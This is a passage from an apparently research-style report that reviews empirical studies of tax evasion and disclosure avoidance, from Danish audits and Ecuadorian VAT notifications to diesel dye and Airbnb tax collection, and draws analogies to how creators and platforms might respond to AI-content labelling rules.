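The audits also helped distinguish evasion from avoidance. At one income threshold, the Danish tax on an extra krone rose from 49% to 62%. Almost five times as many self-employed people reported an income right at that threshold as at nearby levels. The cluster shrank but did not disappear after inspectors corrected the returns. Kleven and colleagues' estimates imply that roughly a third of the response to the higher rate was evasion and the rest was lawful adjustment, such as working less or moving income around. A similar threshold for income from shares attracted an even larger cluster, and the audits barely changed it.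 Tax inspectors thought the owners of private companies were choosing how much to pay themselves in dividends, which is legal. Any evasion the inspectors missed would count as avoidance in this comparison, so the true share of evasion may be higher.

### What the inspectors could not find

Even a thorough audit will probably miss the cash a carpenter takes from a private customer if neither of them writes anything down. The Danish evasion rates are therefore lower bounds. Wages leave plenty of records, so the true rate for third-party-reported income is probably close to the measured one, but the true rate for self-reported income could be much higher.

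The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits random samples of tax returns. Some examiners find more hidden income than others on comparable returns, so the agency estimates what its best examiners would have found if they had handled every case. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, who run a business without a separate company, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

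Even the adjusted figures could be too low, because the best examiners also miss things. In a trial with taxpayers who reported more than $30 million of income, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different problems than the usual examiners did. The figures could also be too high if the examiners who report the most hidden income are sometimes wrong. GAO criticised the IRS for never investigating why its examiners miss so much.

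Anyone who counts unlabelled AI videos will face the same problem. Researchers can check whether a platform labels AI videos they generate and upload themselves, but when they sample strangers' videos, they will recognise only some of the synthetic ones, probably the less convincing ones.

In the United States, as in Denmark, misreporting is very low where the tax office has another source of information and high where it doesn't. The IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income subject to substantial third-party reporting and about 55% of income subject to little or none. In CRFB's *IRS Releases Updated Tax Gap Analysis*, the main example of income with substantial reporting is wages and salaries, on which employers also withhold tax. The 55% is not directly comparable to the Danish 37%, partly because the American estimates include an allowance for undetected evasion.

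Sole proprietors account for more of the underreported tax than any other group. On average in 2014 and 2015, examiners found that about 65% of people with sole proprietor income had underreported it, by around $13,500 each, while 28% had reported it correctly and the rest had reported too much. GAO's examples of sole proprietors include plumbers, gig workers and social media influencers. Influencers therefore belong to the group whose tax reporting is least accurate, and many of them will also have to decide whether to label their AI content.

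These American rates still rest on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the newer figures from the IRS contain little new evidence about behaviour. In October 2024 the agency projected that taxpayers had failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, which implied that they had paid 85% of what they owed, the same share as before. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that for the largest components, the agency applied the old compliance rates to the amounts on newer returns. This method could hardly have detected a change in taxpayers' behaviour, but IRS (2024) ruled one out when it announced the projections, and attributed the growth of the gap to the economy and to changes in the sources of income.

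The IRS had planned to update its tax gap estimates in autumn 2025. Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it made the 2022 projections, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update is late. The 2022 figure was still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) uses data from 2018 to 2024 and estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, but this total is simulated and doesn't include a rate for each type of income. Future tax gap estimates may also be less precise, because the IRS reduced its random sample from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and its officials expect to audit about 4,000 a year.

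### What a threatened audit changes

The Danish experiment continued in 2008, when Kleven and colleagues compared the new returns of people SKAT had audited with those of people it had not. Reported income rose by about 2,550 kroner more per person in the audited group than in the unaudited group, a little under half of what the audits had uncovered the year before. Self-reported income accounted for 91% of the difference. The audits had no statistically significant effect on income reported by third parties, where there had been little evasion.

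The audits probably worked by making people expect to get caught. SKAT contacted taxpayers only when an inspector suspected a problem, so those who knew they had been audited had usually seen the agency find one. Audited creators might react the same way to a penalty for a missing label. But unlike a taxpayer, who has to file under the same name next year, a creator may be able to open a new account.

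SKAT then tested the effect of the threat of an audit alone. About a month before the filing deadline, a randomly chosen third of the employees from both groups received a letter saying that SKAT would certainly audit their return. Another third received a letter giving the chance as 50%, and the rest received no letter. Both letters reminded recipients that they could still change their return.

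Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, fills in tax returns with what third parties have reported and sends them to taxpayers, who can correct them or do nothing. Among employees who got no letter about audits, 13.4% changed the total net income on the prefilled return. A letter raised the share by 1.65 percentage points, to about 15%. Almost all of the additional changes increased taxable income, and the letter that promised an audit had about twice the effect of the letter that gave a 50% chance of one. The effect was larger among people whom SKAT had not audited the year before. Among those it had audited, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, presumably because these people already expected scrutiny.

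Because SKAT chose the recipients at random, the letters must have caused these changes. Many employees had no other income to add, which helps explain why the effect may look small for a threat of certain audit. Kleven and colleagues also point out that a certain audit does not mean certain detection. Someone with undeclared cash could believe the letter and still expect the inspector to find nothing. The experiment provides less evidence about the people with the most to hide, because SKAT found it impractical to send letters to the self-employed.

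Upload forms could be pre-filled like the Danish tax return. A platform that finds a provider's mark in a video could tick the "made with AI" box in advance and let the uploader object. An uploader who wanted to conceal the use of AI would then have to make a false statement, instead of just leaving the box empty. We can't tell from the Danish experiment how much this would help, because every taxpayer in it received a pre-filled return.

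### Letters to firms in Chile

Value-added tax gives some firms a reason to report on each other. Suppose the tax rate is 20%, and a miller sells flour to a baker for 100 euros plus 20 euros of tax. The baker sells the bread for 300 euros plus 60 euros of tax. The baker can subtract the 20 euros paid to the miller from the 60 euros owed to the government, but only with the miller's invoice. A baker who helps the miller hide the sale therefore loses the deduction. People who buy the bread can't deduct the tax, so they don't have this reason to insist on a receipt.

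Dina Pomeranz's *No Taxation without Information* (2015) reports two experiments with the Chilean tax authority that tested how well this paper trail deters evasion. In the first, the authority sent letters warning of a possible audit to randomly chosen firms. These firms then paid more value-added tax than firms that received no letter. The effect was weaker for sales to other businesses, where invoices already left a trail, than for sales to consumers. This suggests that the trail was already deterring evasion before the letters arrived, so there was less evasion for them to reduce.

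As in Denmark, the randomisation supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the letters raised payments, but not that paper trails explain where they worked best, because the authority could not randomly decide which sales went to consumers. Retail sales also tend to be smaller than sales between businesses and are more likely to be paid in cash, which could also explain the pattern. Still, the two studies' results are consistent, although the Danish study concerns people's incomes and the Chilean study concerns firms' sales.

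In the second experiment, the authority told a random selection of firms it suspected of evasion that it was going to audit them. Those firms' suppliers then began to pay more tax too, but their business customers did not. For example, a baker who hides bread sales may also buy some flour without an invoice, because recorded purchases of far more flour than the reported bread requires would look suspicious. Once the baker expects an audit and reports the bread, the baker has reason to demand invoices for all of the flour, and the miller can no longer hide those sales. The threat of an audit therefore also affects a firm's suppliers, as long as the firm gains something by demanding records from them. However, some firms respond to a paper trail by making false claims elsewhere on the return, which limits what the government collects.

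A similar demand could travel up the supply chain for AI content. A newspaper that risks its reputation by printing a fake may insist on signed files from its photographers, who will then want cameras that sign them. An advertiser that has to label synthetic images may ask its agency for signed files too. But a person watching the frying-pan video, like the customer buying bread, has no deduction to lose if the shop keeps no record, even if they might like to know where the video came from.

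The comparison fails when there is no second party. The wages in the Danish study were all paid by employers, and the sales in the Chilean study all had buyers. Even the carpenter paid in cash has a customer who could tell someone about the payment. Someone who makes a picture with a downloaded model on a home computer deals with nobody who might keep a record of it. Neither experiment can show how such a person would respond to a disclosure rule, though the high evasion rates for income that only the taxpayer knows about may give some indication.

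### Asking for anonymous companies

Governments sometimes require an intermediary to create a record that would not otherwise exist. A shell company has no real business, and its owner can use it to hold or move money without being named. Under international standards, firms that set up shell companies for clients should find out who the real owner is. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether these firms do so.

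The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly. They emailed thousands of providers around the world and recorded which ones demanded proof of identity, offered a company without it, refused or did not reply. They also varied the emails at random. Some mentioned the international standards, for example, and others offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Many providers were willing to set up a company without proper identification. Providers in places usually called tax havens asked for it more often than those in the United States and some other rich countries. The researchers could not assign providers to countries at random, so this comparison can't establish why they differed, but tax havens had been under foreign pressure for years to improve their checks. Reminding providers of the standards did not make them more likely to ask for identification, and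 offering them more money made them less likely to ask.

An email exchange is weaker evidence than a completed purchase. A provider that seemed relaxed at first might have demanded a passport before finishing the paperwork, and one that never replied might have been suspicious or merely busy. The researchers also tested whether providers asked for documents, and asking for them is easier than checking that they are genuine. But the randomly varied emails show that providers adjusted their checks according to what the client would pay.

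Not every third party has an employer's incentive to report accurately. An employer usually deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so it pays more tax if it helps an employee hide them. A provider of shell companies earns its fee from the person who wants secrecy and may lose the sale by asking questions. A generator or hosting service whose customers prefer unmarked files is in much the same position.

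## What firms and taxpayers do instead when reporting rules tighten

When a tax office starts checking one figure on a return, a firm can correct that figure and falsify another. It can also stay too small for the stricter rules, move its money out of their reach, give up whatever made it subject to them, or file a report with very little information. Researchers have found evidence of all five responses, mostly by comparing firms or bank deposits before and after a change in the law. Causes are harder to establish this way than in Denmark and Chile, where the tax authority sent letters to recipients chosen at random.

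### Admitting one figure and inflating another

Ecuador's tax authority, the SRI, collected data on firms' sales for several years before it made much use of them. Any firm that wanted to deduct its purchases from value-added tax had to list its suppliers and what it had paid each one. The SRI could work out a firm's minimum revenue from the purchases its customers had listed and from customs, bank and card records. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notifications to firms that had declared less than this minimum, asking them to amend their old returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines how the firms responded.

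Most firms did not respond to the emails, and only 11% to 19% filed an amended return, depending on the tax year. Some of the others never saw the request, since about 7% of the emails for the two later years bounced. But many probably expected no consequences. Under Ecuadorian law, the SRI could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered a written notice by hand, and it lacked the resources to do that for thousands of firms.

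The firms that did respond told the SRI what it already knew. For two of the three tax years, the SRI included its own revenue figure in the notification, and 36% of the firms that amended their returns declared exactly that amount. Firms that raised their reported revenue added about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between the SRI's figure and their original return. For the other year, the SRI said only that it had found a gap, and firms added 36 cents per dollar. Because the SRI's figure was a minimum, even the firms that matched it were probably still hiding some sales.

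The additional revenue produced little tax, because firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. In the SRI's sample notification, a firm declared $190,500 in revenue and the SRI counted $255,300. If that firm behaved like the average one, it would add about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, and its tax would rise by about $500. If it declared the full amount and left its costs unchanged, its tax would rise by almost $14,000.

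Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the SRI could check only by sending an inspector. They could add costs partly because some had previously left out genuine ones. The SRI looked for suspiciously low profit rates, and a $100 profit is less suspicious on sales of $1,000 than on sales of $1 million. A firm that wants to report a small profit is therefore safer reporting low sales too, even if that means not claiming some of its costs. On 26% of all returns, firms reported lower costs than third parties had reported for them, although this was much rarer among firms that owed tax.

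The main doubt about the study is that some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that had forgotten to report part of its business would also add both sales and costs when it corrected the mistake. Carrillo and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Of the notified firms, 28% had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident. The profit rate on the added business was also unrelated to the rate firms had first reported. They conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably false, but they can't say how many. It is much clearer that the notifications prompted the changes, because firms that received none almost never amended their returns.

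Firms that ignored the SRI's email owed most of the missing tax, so the government lost more by not following up than it did to false costs. If every firm notified about 2009 and 2010 had declared the SRI's figure and changed nothing else, tax revenue would have risen by $193 million. The same calculation for the firms that amended their returns gives only about $23 million. The notifications actually raised about $2 million.

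Firms in richer countries also offset new reports of their income by changing other parts of their tax returns. Since 2011 the IRS has received Form 1099-K, which shows how much each business takes in card payments. Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, in *Does Credit-card Information Reporting Improve Small-business Tax Compliance?*, studied sole proprietors who declared receipts equal to the total on this form or slightly above it, because the form had probably influenced them. It made them more likely to declare a business at all, and those who filed reported up to 24% more in receipts. But they also reported higher expenses, which nobody else reports to the IRS, and these offset most of the increase in receipts. The study's main weakness is its choice of taxpayers. People whose declared receipts are almost all card payments may not be typical of small business owners, and the IRS did not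 decide at random whose payments it would learn about.

In Denmark, third parties reported almost all income, so taxpayers had little left to falsify. The new reports in Ecuador and the United States covered revenue but left costs largely unchecked. The EU's labelling exemption for AI text that an editor has reviewed leaves a similar gap. A watermark might prove that AI wrote a text, but it cannot show how carefully an editor read it. A publisher who can no longer deny using AI could claim that somebody reviewed the text, and an inspector would find that claim about as hard to test as a firm's administrative costs.

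### Staying below the limit

Many duties apply only to firms above a certain size. If firms did not respond to the limit, the number of firms would change gradually with size. Suppose each €50,000 band of revenue contains about 100 firms, except that the band just below a limit contains 150 and the band just above it contains 60. Roughly 50 firms have probably kept themselves under the limit. Economists call this clustering below a limit *bunching*.

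In Spain, a special unit of the tax agency monitors firms whose reported revenue exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Under the Radar*, Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms bunched just below this threshold. They inferred from the firms' reported spending on staff and materials that many were understating their revenue rather than limiting their growth. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because bunching doesn't show how firms kept their reported revenue below the threshold, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez lacked the kind of random audits that Kleven and colleagues had in Denmark.

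Bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. This is compatible with the results from Chile, where letters threatening an audit had less effect on sales that already left a trail, because the Chilean letters brought no additional inspectors. A unit with the staff to compare invoices can check much more of a firm's sales if the customers keep their invoices than if they are shoppers paying cash. Firms whose customers keep invoices therefore have more to fear from crossing the limit. If the same applies to AI content, a platform will have more reason to stay under a size limit when most files carry marks that it would have to read and display.

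Similar size thresholds determine how much of their accounts private companies in Europe must publish. EU law classifies companies by total assets, sales and number of employees, and a company generally moves up a class when it exceeds two of the three thresholds. In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (2018), Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found unusually many firms just below such thresholds. They argue that these firms wanted to keep information from competitors, customers and suppliers.

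A company can often stay below a disclosure threshold lawfully. If its assets are slightly over the limit, it can use spare cash to repay a loan before the end of the year, which reduces its total assets without changing the business. The motive is harder to establish because compulsory audits often begin at the same size as fuller disclosure, so some firms may be more concerned with avoiding the cost of an audit than with avoiding publicity.

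Only firms near a limit can respond in this way. A company with twice the permitted sales would have to split up or turn away half its customers. Limits based on audience, such as the million monthly users at which California's AI Transparency Act used to apply, are probably harder to stay under than limits based on revenue, since a firm can delay an invoice more easily than it can send visitors away. The EU's exemption for personal deepfakes has no numerical limit, so researchers cannot look for bunching there.

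### Moving to a place or asset the rule does not cover

In 2009, G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they agreed to share bank information. A haven could satisfy them by signing a minimum number of treaties. Each treaty covered only one partner country and allowed that country's tax office to ask about particular people it suspected. Some havens signed treaties with each other to reach the minimum.

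Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used statistics on how much money each country's residents hold in each haven's banks. They compared pairs of countries that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not. If France had a treaty with one haven but not another, they could see whether French money left the first and arrived in the second. Deposits fell only modestly after a treaty, and they rose in havens that had no treaty with the owners' country. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that tax evaders had mostly moved their money to less cooperative havens instead of bringing it home.

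The statistics record the formal holder of an account, who may not be the real owner. If a French saver puts a Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the statistics count the deposit as Panamanian instead of French, though the money has not moved. Some of the apparent movement may therefore have been a change in the named holder. This affects estimates of how much money changed banks, but the French tax office learns nothing either way.

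Governments later closed many of the gaps between treaties. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks report foreign customers' accounts every year without waiting for a request, and the tax authorities of participating countries exchange the reports. The United States did not join. In *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020), Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found that foreigners' deposits in havens fell when the havens adopted the standard, while deposits in the United States appeared to rise. They could study only the first few years, and people have many reasons other than avoiding reporting to keep money in American banks.

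The standard covers financial accounts but not property. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry examined records of British property owned through foreign companies and found that purchases through companies in tax havens increased after countries committed to the standard. They used leaked documents to identify some of the real buyers, and found that the increase came from residents of countries the new rules affected. They estimate that a substantial part of the money that left havens went into property. However, the leaks reveal only some of the buyers, and wealthy foreigners also buy houses in London for reasons unrelated to bank reporting.

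The tax studies may understate how readily creators would switch generators to avoid provenance marks, because switching takes a few minutes, whereas moving a fortune usually takes longer and requires a banker and a lawyer. But many creators care little about marks they cannot see and will use whichever generator makes the best pictures.

### Giving up the listing

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act made it more expensive to be registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires registered companies to publish regular accounts. A company with no more than a few hundred registered shareholders could deregister and stop publishing accounts, even though investors could still trade its shares in less regulated markets. Investors call this "going dark". A broker who holds shares for thousands of customers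 may count as a single registered shareholder, so some companies with many investors can also go dark.

In *Why do firms go dark?* (2008), Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang found a surge in these deregistrations and attributed it largely to the Act. Many of the companies were struggling and could save money by leaving. But the researchers also found signs that some controlling shareholders wanted less scrutiny, especially in companies where outside investors had little protection.

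Share prices fell sharply when companies announced that they were going dark. Investors may have been reacting to the loss of information, or to what insiders might do with less outside scrutiny. They may also have taken the announcement as a sign of trouble in the business, in which case the price would have fallen even if the company had kept publishing accounts. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. The Act also followed a stock market crash that had left many small companies with little reason to stay listed, so some might have gone dark even without it.

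Each of these companies stopped filing altogether, so it withheld far more than a firm that bunches below a limit. Its outside shareholders had bought shares in a company that published accounts, and they still held those shares after it stopped. Taking the company private would normally have required the owners to buy them out.

An AI provider could similarly leave the European market by blocking users there. It would gain less than a company that goes dark, because Article 50 still applies when people in the EU use the system's output. That rule does little for European viewers if the provider has no European office and ignores the law, because clips made elsewhere will still appear in their feeds.

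### Filing a report that says little

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. A company can meet this requirement by warning that a recession would hurt sales, which is true of nearly every business. Its lawyers have reason to prefer such warnings, because shareholders may sue over a risk the company left out but are unlikely to sue because it listed too many.

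In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence used software to sort the contents of nearly two decades of American annual reports by topic. The reports grew longer, more repetitive and harder to read, with more standard phrases and fewer specific facts. New disclosure requirements accounted for most of the added length, and risk descriptions were among the largest contributors. However, the study has no comparison group of similar companies that were not subject to the new requirements. Business also became more complicated in those years, so some of the added text may have been necessary.

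Feng Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, found that companies with lower earnings published reports that were harder to read. Managers may have been hiding bad news. But a company that lost money on a foreign subsidiary also has more to explain than one that had a good year, and measures of sentence and word length can't be used to distinguish evasive writing from writing about a complicated subject.

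John Campbell and colleagues (2014) give a more favourable account in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors' assessments of the companies also reflected the contents of the risk sections, so investors learned something from them even if much of the wording was standard. None of these studies measures how much of the information regulators wanted is missing, which would require knowing what an honest, clearly written report would have contained.

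Vague disclosure is especially hard to police because deciding that a report or an AI label is too vague takes judgement, and companies will dispute that judgement.

### Getting the rule withdrawn

Companies can also try to have the duty abolished. In January 2021 the US Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, who owned or controlled them. The law was meant to expose the owners of shell companies like those in the *Global Shell Games* experiment. The duty took effect in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. Those that already existed had a year to file.

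Business groups fought the law in the courts and in Washington. In December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide. The next month, the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms, led 60 trade associations in backing a repeal bill (NFIB, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a letter in which dozens of associations asked the new president to delay enforcement indefinitely. They complained that owners risked fines of up to $500 a day and that hackers might steal their personal details from the database.

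On 18 February 2025 the last nationwide court order against the law lapsed, and FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March for most companies. On 2 March the Treasury suspended enforcement against American citizens and companies. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to file, but they only had to name their foreign owners. FinCEN expected an average of 11,667 companies a year to file under the narrower rule.

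FinCEN estimated that the change would save companies about $9 billion a year. It could not reliably estimate the value of the information it was giving up, and called its earlier estimates partly speculative. It conceded that the exemption might help criminals, but pointed out that banks would still have to ask companies about their owners when opening accounts.

The exemption came soon after the lobbying, but the lobbying may not have caused it, because the administration may already have wanted to grant it. According to the Chamber of Commerce letter, Vice President Vance had co-sponsored a repeal bill as a senator, and the House had voted 420 to 1 for one of the bills to delay or repeal the law. President Trump also ordered a general reduction in regulation that January.

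The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026. FinCEN announced at the same time that it would delete what Americans had already reported, which small-business lobbyists had also demanded. Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues explain in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* that the agency will not confirm individual deletions but will post a notice when it has finished. In *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), lawyers at GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that FinCEN had no valid ground for skipping the 60-day delay that normally applies to major rules.

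The narrower rule is also easy to avoid. FinCEN kept the reporting duty for companies formed abroad because it considered them the greater risk to national security. But a company formed in Delaware is exempt even if all its owners are foreign, so a foreigner who wants secrecy can set up the company there.

On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop FinCEN from deleting data. They say the exemption frees more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover, according to *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (Singh, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had defended it in August as relief for millions of law-abiding owners. The suit has not yet changed anyone's duties, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General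 Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

The Act remains law. The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike it down so that no later administration could apply it to American companies again (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). The Court has declined to hear two challenges to the Act (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). A future government could therefore restore the reporting duty, but companies would have to file again if FinCEN has deleted their reports by then.

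Companies that complied promptly fared worse than those that waited, which spent little or nothing. FinCEN estimated that companies had incurred about 40% of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024. Other firms may therefore wait the next time a disclosure rule faces lawsuits and a change of government. AI companies also have some reason to wait, since California rewrote providers' duties within weeks of their taking effect.

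### Which response destroyed the most disclosure

The studies measure different things, including reported profits, numbers of firms and bank deposits, so any ranking of the five responses is rough. Offsetting false figures probably ranks first. Ecuadorian firms offset about 96% of the extra revenue they reported by also reporting higher costs, and almost any firm whose costs go unchecked can do the same. The SRI still learned more about their sales.

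Moving money probably comes second. Owners of any size can do it, and their tax offices can no longer see the money they move, but only a modest share of deposits left after each treaty. Going dark removes more information per company than any other response, but it ranks third because few companies have few enough registered shareholders to do it, and those that do are mostly small. Bunching comes fourth because it is practical only for firms near a limit, and a firm just below one usually still has to report something.

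Vague reporting can't be ranked with any confidence. Any company that files can do it, so the total loss could exceed all the others, but Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that a good deal of information still gets through. The withdrawal of the American ownership rule is easier to rank. If the states' figure is right, the withdrawal ended a larger share of the required disclosure than any of the five.

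## Studies that moved the duty to another link in the chain

Governments have sometimes responded to evasion by moving a duty from the people evading it to someone else in the supply chain. When American cities made Airbnb collect lodging tax instead of its hosts, they went from collecting the tax on almost no Airbnb stays to collecting it on practically all of them. In the simplest economic models, such a move changes nothing. But the duty can also fall on someone who doesn't have the required information. When the US government made manufacturers report where the metals in their products came from, many investigated and still couldn't find out.

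### Why it should not matter who hands over the tax

Suppose a city taxes rented rooms at 10 euros a night. If hosts have to send in the tax, they list their rooms at 100 euros and keep 90. If guests have to send it in, a guest willing to spend 100 euros in total will pay the host only 90. Either way, the guest spends 100 euros and the host keeps 90, which economists call tax-collection invariance. How the cost of the tax is split between guests and hosts depends on how easily each can go elsewhere, not on who sends the money to the city.

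The argument assumes that whoever owes the tax pays it. Suppose all hosts evade the tax. Competition will then push the price below 100 euros, perhaps to 92, because hosts aren't covering the tax. If the city then collects the tax from every guest, the guest's total rises from 92 to 100 euros, the host's share falls from 92 to 90, and the city gets 10 euros a night instead of nothing. In *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2016) argue more generally that invariance fails when some parties can evade more easily than others.

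This lets researchers detect evasion without auditing anyone. If hosts had been honest, the listed price would have dropped by the full 10 euros when the duty moved, and guests would have paid the same total as before. If hosts had been evading, the listed price would hardly have moved, and guests would have paid more.

### Red dye in untaxed diesel

The United States taxes diesel burned in road vehicles, but not diesel for other uses. Heating oil is also untaxed and works just as well in a truck. Before 1993, a trucker could fill up with untaxed fuel, and an inspector who looked in the tank would have seen nothing wrong. Proving the evasion meant following the paperwork back through the companies that had sold the fuel.

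In October 1993 the federal government began requiring that red dye be added to untaxed diesel at the point of distribution. Inspectors could then identify untaxed fuel in a truck on the highway by its color, without the paperwork. *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) found that diesel sales rose 26% after the change, while heating oil sales fell by a similar amount.

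Economic growth could explain the rise in diesel sales, but not the fall in heating oil sales at the same time. The effect was larger in states with higher diesel taxes, where evasion had been most profitable, and in states where audits were probably more expensive. Households burn more heating oil in cold weather, while trucks' fuel use doesn't rise in the same way. Heating oil sales responded less to temperature before the dye was introduced than afterwards, which suggests that a good deal of the oil had been going into trucks.

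Evasion had also limited how much revenue the government could gain by raising the tax rate. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that before the dye, a 10% increase in the rate raised revenue by about 6%, and that without evasion it would have raised it by 8.5%.

Diesel tax collections also rose. According to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996), they were about $1.2 billion, or 22.5%, higher in 1994 than in 1993, excluding the effect of a rate increase. After allowing for refunds and economic growth, the Treasury attributed up to $700 million of the increase to better compliance. That figure covers all the new diesel tax rules, not just the dye.

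Some evaders adapted to the dye. In the 2007 working paper of the same name, Marion and Muehlegger report that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, two undyed alternatives, rose after the rule began. How fuel sales responded to prices and tax rates also suggested new methods of evasion. The National Academies report that, across fuel taxes, new schemes appeared soon after each attempt to stop the old ones. Still, the 26% rise in diesel sales is net of any such switching, so the dye achieved a lot even though it covered only some of the fuels a truck can burn.

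A generator that doesn't mark its output is the equivalent of kerosene for a creator who wants to hide the use of AI.

### Collecting diesel tax further upstream

Dye identifies fuel after its sale, but a state can also reduce evasion by collecting the tax before the fuel reaches the people most likely to evade. Some American states have collected diesel tax from retailers, others have collected it from the distributors and wholesalers who supply them, and some have switched from one to the other. Kopczuk and colleagues used these differences to test whether the collection point matters.

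They first looked at prices. Suppose a state raises its tax by 10 cents a gallon. If retailers pay the tax on every gallon, their costs rise by 10 cents, and they will probably pass most of that on to drivers. If they leave three gallons in ten off their returns, their average cost rises by only 7 cents, and competition will tend to keep the price increase smaller. When a state instead collects the tax from suppliers who evade less, retailers buy fuel with the tax already in the price, so drivers should pay more of the increase.

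Drivers bore substantially more of a tax increase when states collected the tax upstream than when they collected it from retailers. The states also received more revenue when they collected from wholesalers. Evasion explains both results. Weaker competition among filling stations could also have raised pump prices, but it is hard to see why it would have brought in more tax.

States did not choose their collection points at random, though. A government that moves collection upstream because it is worried about fraud may also send out more inspectors, who would then account for some of the extra revenue. The comparison also measures only how much less wholesalers evade than retailers, not how much wholesalers evade overall. Small retailers and distributors could simply leave gallons off their returns, according to the National Academies, but organised crime also ran large and elaborate fuel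 tax frauds.

### Airbnb takes over from its hosts

Kopczuk and colleagues lacked the data to estimate how much tax retailers had been evading. *Inferring Tax Compliance from Pass-Through*, by Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, estimates evasion for Airbnb rentals. Many American cities and states tax short stays, and Airbnb hosts used to be responsible for paying. To penalise hosts who didn't pay, a city first had to find them, which was expensive. In 2014, Airbnb began signing agreements with state and local governments to add the tax to each guest's bill and send them the money directly. It had signed more than 275 of these agreements by the time of the study.

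The study used data on more than 170,000 properties in 61 tax jurisdictions. An agreement took effect in 38 of these between February 2015 and June 2017, and the other 23 had none. The study compared prices before and after each agreement with prices over the same months elsewhere in the same metropolitan area. Prices in the two groups moved together until the agreements began.

For a tax of 10%, the price hosts received fell by 2.4% and the total guests paid rose by 7.6%. If every host had been paying the tax, the price hosts received would have fallen by about 10%. The researchers therefore concluded that hosts had paid tax on at most 24% of bookings.

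This is an upper limit because hosts had two reasons to cut their prices. Those who had been paying the tax no longer needed to cover it. But all hosts also faced weaker demand once guests had to pay tax, and bookings fell by 3.6%. Separating the two effects requires knowing how hosts respond to lower earnings. In an earlier study of Airbnb, Chiara Farronato and Andrey Fradkin estimated that hosts supply about 2.16% fewer nights when they earn 1% less per night. On that estimate, 3.6% fewer nights means that hosts' earnings per night fell by about 1.7%. The remaining 0.7 percentage points of the price cut must be tax that some hosts had been paying and no longer owed. With a 10% tax, that implies a compliance rate of about 7%.

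Bibler, Grigolon and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Tax Compliance from Variation in Tax Policy*, estimated hosts' response directly instead of borrowing an estimate. They inferred it from how prices and bookings moved with the number of arriving airline passengers and with Google searches for hotels and Airbnb rooms, which affect demand without affecting anyone's tax. In the main results, hosts had paid tax on between zero and 1.6% of bookings, and the most cautious estimate was 3.5%. Professional hosts had a compliance rate clearly above zero.

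Some of the other hosts may not have known that they owed tax. The studies measure unpaid tax, so they cannot distinguish ignorance from concealment. The distinction made no difference to the cities, because moving the duty to Airbnb dealt with both.

Both papers assume that compliance became complete once Airbnb took over, but neither measures it. The assumption is reasonable for bookings on the site, since guests cannot book there without paying the tax. A host and a guest could avoid the tax by arranging a stay privately, but Airbnb prevents them from exchanging contact details before booking, and the number of listings did not change noticeably after the agreements. The estimates also depend on guests noticing the tax. If they overlooked it, prices would have fallen less and hosts would look less honest than they were. Airbnb included the tax in the price on each property's main page,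 so most guests probably noticed it.

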